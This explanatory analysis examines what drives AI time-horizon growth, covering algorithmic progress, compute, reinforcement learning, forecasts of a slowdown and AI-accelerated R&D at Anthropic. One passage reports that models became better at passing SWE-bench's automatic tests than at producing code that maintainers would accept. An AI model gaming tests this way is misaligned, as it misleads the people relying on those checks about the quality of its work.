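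The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave larger efficiency gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the better balance between model size and data introduced by Chinchilla contributes another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which treats the transformer's advantage as the same at every scale, credits it with about 20% of the gains over nine years.

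When an algorithm's value depends on scale, compute and algorithms don't have separate contributions. Suppose a new method is worth twice the compute for a small model and 20 times the compute for a model 100 times larger. A developer that adopts the method and scales up 100-fold gains a factor of 2,000 in effective compute. The order of the two steps doesn't affect the final model, but it changes the share of the gain credited to software. If the developer adopts the method first, the method contributes a factor of 2 and the scaling a factor of 1,000, so software accounts for 9% of the gain on a log scale. If it scales up first, the scaling contributes a factor of 100 and the method a factor of 20, so software accounts for 39%.

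The choice of baseline matters especially for METR's trend because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs came before the first data point. Dividing the 3,360-fold total gain by the 352-fold gain from that switch leaves less than a tenfold gain from everything else that Gundlach and colleagues count. Spread over 2017 to 2023, that is less than 1.5 times a year, far below the other estimate of 3.5. Their total excludes improvements in training data and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), which they consider too uncertain to include, and their experiments do not cover post-training. If both estimates are right, these omitted improvements must account for much of the difference.

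*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Gundlach and colleagues' results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models. Tadepalli isolates the part that does not depend on scale, which is only about 1.1 times a year. The last three rows of the table use these rates in Tadepalli's formula.

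| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Software share |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 0.46 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times | 0.40 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.38 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part | 1.1 times | 0.06 |

The lower rows suggest that a share of 0.46 could overstate how much growth would continue if compute stopped growing, because gains that appear only at larger scale would stop too. The 0.06 figure is probably too pessimistic, since it omits post-training and is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to systems that used many orders of magnitude more compute.

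This objection affects the elasticity less than it affects compute's share of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, capabilities may respond differently to better algorithms than to more compute, and scaling studies measure only the response to compute. A slope within Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 still estimates how more compute affects a model trained with a 2024 method, but it can't show how much of the growth since 2019 would have happened without the extra compute.

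## Post-training, research compute and forecasts of a slowdown

Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute, so slower compute growth may slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues included this link in a causal model of time horizons and used it to forecast the effect of a slowdown in compute growth.

### A model in which experiments drive algorithms

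The model starts from the growth identity, in which time horizon depends on effective compute. It then adds an equation for algorithmic efficiency A, borrowed from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and b determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

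g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^b

If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value once the top and bottom grow equally fast. That happens when

g(A) = (λ/b) · g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months, so they ignore the transition. They also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which is then the growth rate of R&D compute, R. Substituting into the growth identity gives

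g(h) = ε · (1 + λ/b) · g(R)

If the elasticity ε is constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. The case for a constant ε is that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if ε had changed over that period, one of those rates would have changed too.

An elasticity of 0.454 and a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI give a multiplier of about 0.89, so horizons should grow slightly more slowly than R&D compute. This fits reasonably well with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate. But the compute series is rough, because Whitfill and colleagues built it from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, then guessed at chip types, prices and utilization to convert dollars into FLOP.

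The equation omits researchers, which is a strong simplification. When the team added them, with about two-thirds of the weight on labor and one-third on experimental compute, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, and that growth accounts for roughly a tenth of horizon growth in this version.

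In the causal model, the 46% of horizon growth credited to software also depends on compute growth, so halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 50%. If algorithms improved independently of compute, the cut would be 27%, half of the 54% credited to compute. If R&D compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fade before long as ideas got harder to find.

The effect of a limit on compute therefore depends on which compute is limited. A cap on the size of training runs that left experiments free to grow would preserve the 46%. A shortage of chips would affect both training and experiments, although a developer could protect its training runs for a while by cutting back on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, so moving everything to training would allow one tenfold increase, equal to about 18 months of growth at 4.5 times a year,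 but would leave no compute for experiments.

### The slowdown forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and held growth at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Projected compute stays near the old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

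If the old trend continued, a model would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown this would happen in 2033. The delays for other milestones vary widely.

| Task length | Success rate | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | Falling | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

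A slowdown has little effect on milestones that models reach before it starts, but every doubling after that takes longer. Milestones with longer tasks or higher success rates need more of these slow doublings, so they are delayed more. The case with falling returns uses the curved fit to the Llama and Qwen data. That fit was only slightly better than the straight one, but using it increases a delay from two years to seven.

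Time horizons have already grown faster than the baseline. METR's original 207-day doubling time, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, gives a 40-hour horizon in late 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached about that level a year earlier. This casts doubt on the assumed ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, but it doesn't test the predicted slowdown, which had not begun.

Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do AI research and speed up their own improvement without additional compute, because experimental compute is the model's only input to algorithmic progress. They consider the forecasts valid only while compute is the main bottleneck, or until such a feedback loop begins.

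### Why horizons grew faster after 2023

The faster trend since 2023 tests the proportional model. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days over that period in METR's January 2026 data, and METR's November update estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year. With a multiplier near 1, R&D compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year under the model.

Spending has not grown that fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. These figures are in dollars and include serving customers, so they are an imperfect guide to R&D compute. But even if each dollar bought 50% more compute every year, compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year at OpenAI and sixfold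 at Anthropic. Across the industry, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly still, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 after a surge in 2023, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Reinforcement learning could explain the gap, because at first it used very little compute. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for text prediction, a developer can increase it 100-fold while only doubling total training compute. The next 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50. On this account, developers got a large one-time gain in horizons from relatively little extra compute, and growth in horizons should return to roughly its old rate once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training.

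Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the phase in which developers can scale up reinforcement learning cheaply will end soon. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute (the compute a model uses while answering).

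A slowdown in 2026 would have supported this account. Instead, METR's November update shows horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months, with no sign of a return to doubling every seven months. However, the one-time gain may be lasting longer than expected. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

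### Was it run-time compute?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord also argues that most of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them produce longer answers. The paper compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that Ord assumes it was trained from. Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and measured how far the earlier model fell below that line. This gap is the benefit of reinforcement learning at equal run-time compute, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

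| Benchmark | Gain at equal run-time compute | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

All three benchmarks consist of mathematics or science questions, which only loosely resemble METR's long software tasks. The split is also somewhat artificial, because the earlier model had not learned to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Epoch AI similarly points out that before reinforcement learning, models could not complete many of METR's tasks at any run-time budget. But it agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning lets models complete such tasks largely by making longer outputs productive.

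If run-time compute drove the trend, rising costs should eventually stop it, because a developer pays for training once but pays for run-time compute every time someone uses the model. Ryan Greenblatt responded in February 2026 with Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A task that takes a person ten hours requires more tokens than one that takes an hour, just as it costs more in wages. Greenblatt therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to the human cost of the same task.

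Ord proposes a similar test in another essay. If horizons and costs both triple every year, AI stays equally competitive with people. It becomes less competitive only if costs grow faster than horizons.

METR's public token counts support Greenblatt on this point. At market prices, successful attempts near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not trended upward from one leading model to the next. Horizons still double about every three months when each attempt is limited to 1/32 of the human cost. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length, so the true average could be higher than 3%. But this selection could hide a rising trend only if it had become stronger over time.

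This evidence is more about whether run-time compute is affordable than about whether it caused horizons to lengthen. Total run-time compute per task has risen enormously, and horizons would be much shorter without it. But a developer can keep increasing it in proportion to task length without making AI more expensive than the people it replaces.

### Was it training data?

If task-relevant data drives the trend, horizons depend on how much a developer spends on training tasks similar to METR's, and a chip shortage would slow their growth less than the causal model predicts. Progress should also be fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

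Some results from 2026 fit that pattern. METR's *Notes* summarizes research in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Models had become better at passing tests than at producing code that people would accept. But Epoch AI's general capability index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Training on tasks that resemble METR's can't explain that unless the skills transfer widely or developers also trained on tasks that resemble those in most other benchmarks.

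The data explanation is also hard to separate from reinforcement learning, because developers need tasks to train on, and more good tasks let them use more compute productively. Public data don't show how much each contributed.

### Effective compute in place of calendar time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in December 2025 that also links time horizon to effective compute instead of release date. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' analysis, the model allows successive doublings of time horizon to get easier. The intuition is that a system able to complete one-year projects may need few new skills to complete two-year ones.

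A simple version shows how much this matters. Suppose the first doubling requires an increase D in the logarithm of effective compute, and each later doubling requires a fraction q of the previous increase. The total needed for n doublings is

D · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = D · (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

With q = 1, every doubling takes the same multiple of effective compute, which is the power law that Whitfill and colleagues assume. If q is greater than 1, returns fall. If q is 0.9, the total can never exceed 10D, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. With an elasticity of 0.454 at the start, D corresponds to a factor of 4.6, and 10D to about 6.6 orders of magnitude. (An infinite horizon means only that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.)

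A forecast based on effective compute predicts slower growth in time horizons if chips become scarce and faster growth if AI helps to find better algorithms. A straight line against time accounts for neither possibility, but it has predicted well. A time horizon that started at o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubled every 131 days would reach 40 hours by METR's update of 20 November 2026, which is almost exactly the value for GPT-6 Astra.

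That success depends on the choice of trend line. METR's longer trend, with its 207-day doubling time, gives only about 13 hours for the same date. The match also doesn't rule out that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the doubling time started at 131 days and shrank by 10% with each doubling, the prediction would be about 89 hours. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of 11, so the difference between 40 and 89 hours is well within the error for a single model.

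Forecasts from this kind of model also depend on many uncertain inputs. METR's Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters. His version, also listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

### Anthropic's acceleration and the compute bottleneck

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether compute limits research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not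 explain this. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The public evidence is mainly based on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, not on time horizons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview instead of sustained acceleration. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

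AI help with research probably doesn't explain the faster horizon trend as a whole. That trend began around 2024, and METR's baseline for Anthropic covers much of the same period, so the doubling is in addition to the faster trend.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must improve algorithms about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The software shares calculated from time horizons give similar figures. If software accounts for a share s of progress, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is 3.2 for a share of 0.46 and 2.5 for 0.65.

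Cotra then assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labor. Given some uncertainty in the speed-up, this implies that AI must make researchers four to nine times as productive. The figure rises to perhaps ten as easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Kwa, in a July note for METR (2026), guessed that a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 would double overall progress. The gap between 3.5 and 10 comes largely from different assumptions about how labor and compute combine, which nobody has measured well.

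Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% figure overstates AI's contribution. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand experimental compute as productivity rose. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If both inputs rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of 80% is 44%. The argument is plausible, but it infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives. METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish how much experimental compute grew, and Anthropic's total spending doesn't show how much went to experiments.

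The strict version of the causal model looks too simple. For compute alone to double the pace of progress, the yearly growth factor of R&D compute would have to be squared, for example from 4 to 16. Adding AI labor makes the acceleration easier to explain and weakens the predicted effect of a compute slowdown. In the version that includes researchers, if AI raises effective research labor tenfold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 29%, compared with 45% in the original calculation. The real cut would probably be larger, because AI systems doing research also need chips, and slower progress in AI would slow the growth of their labor.
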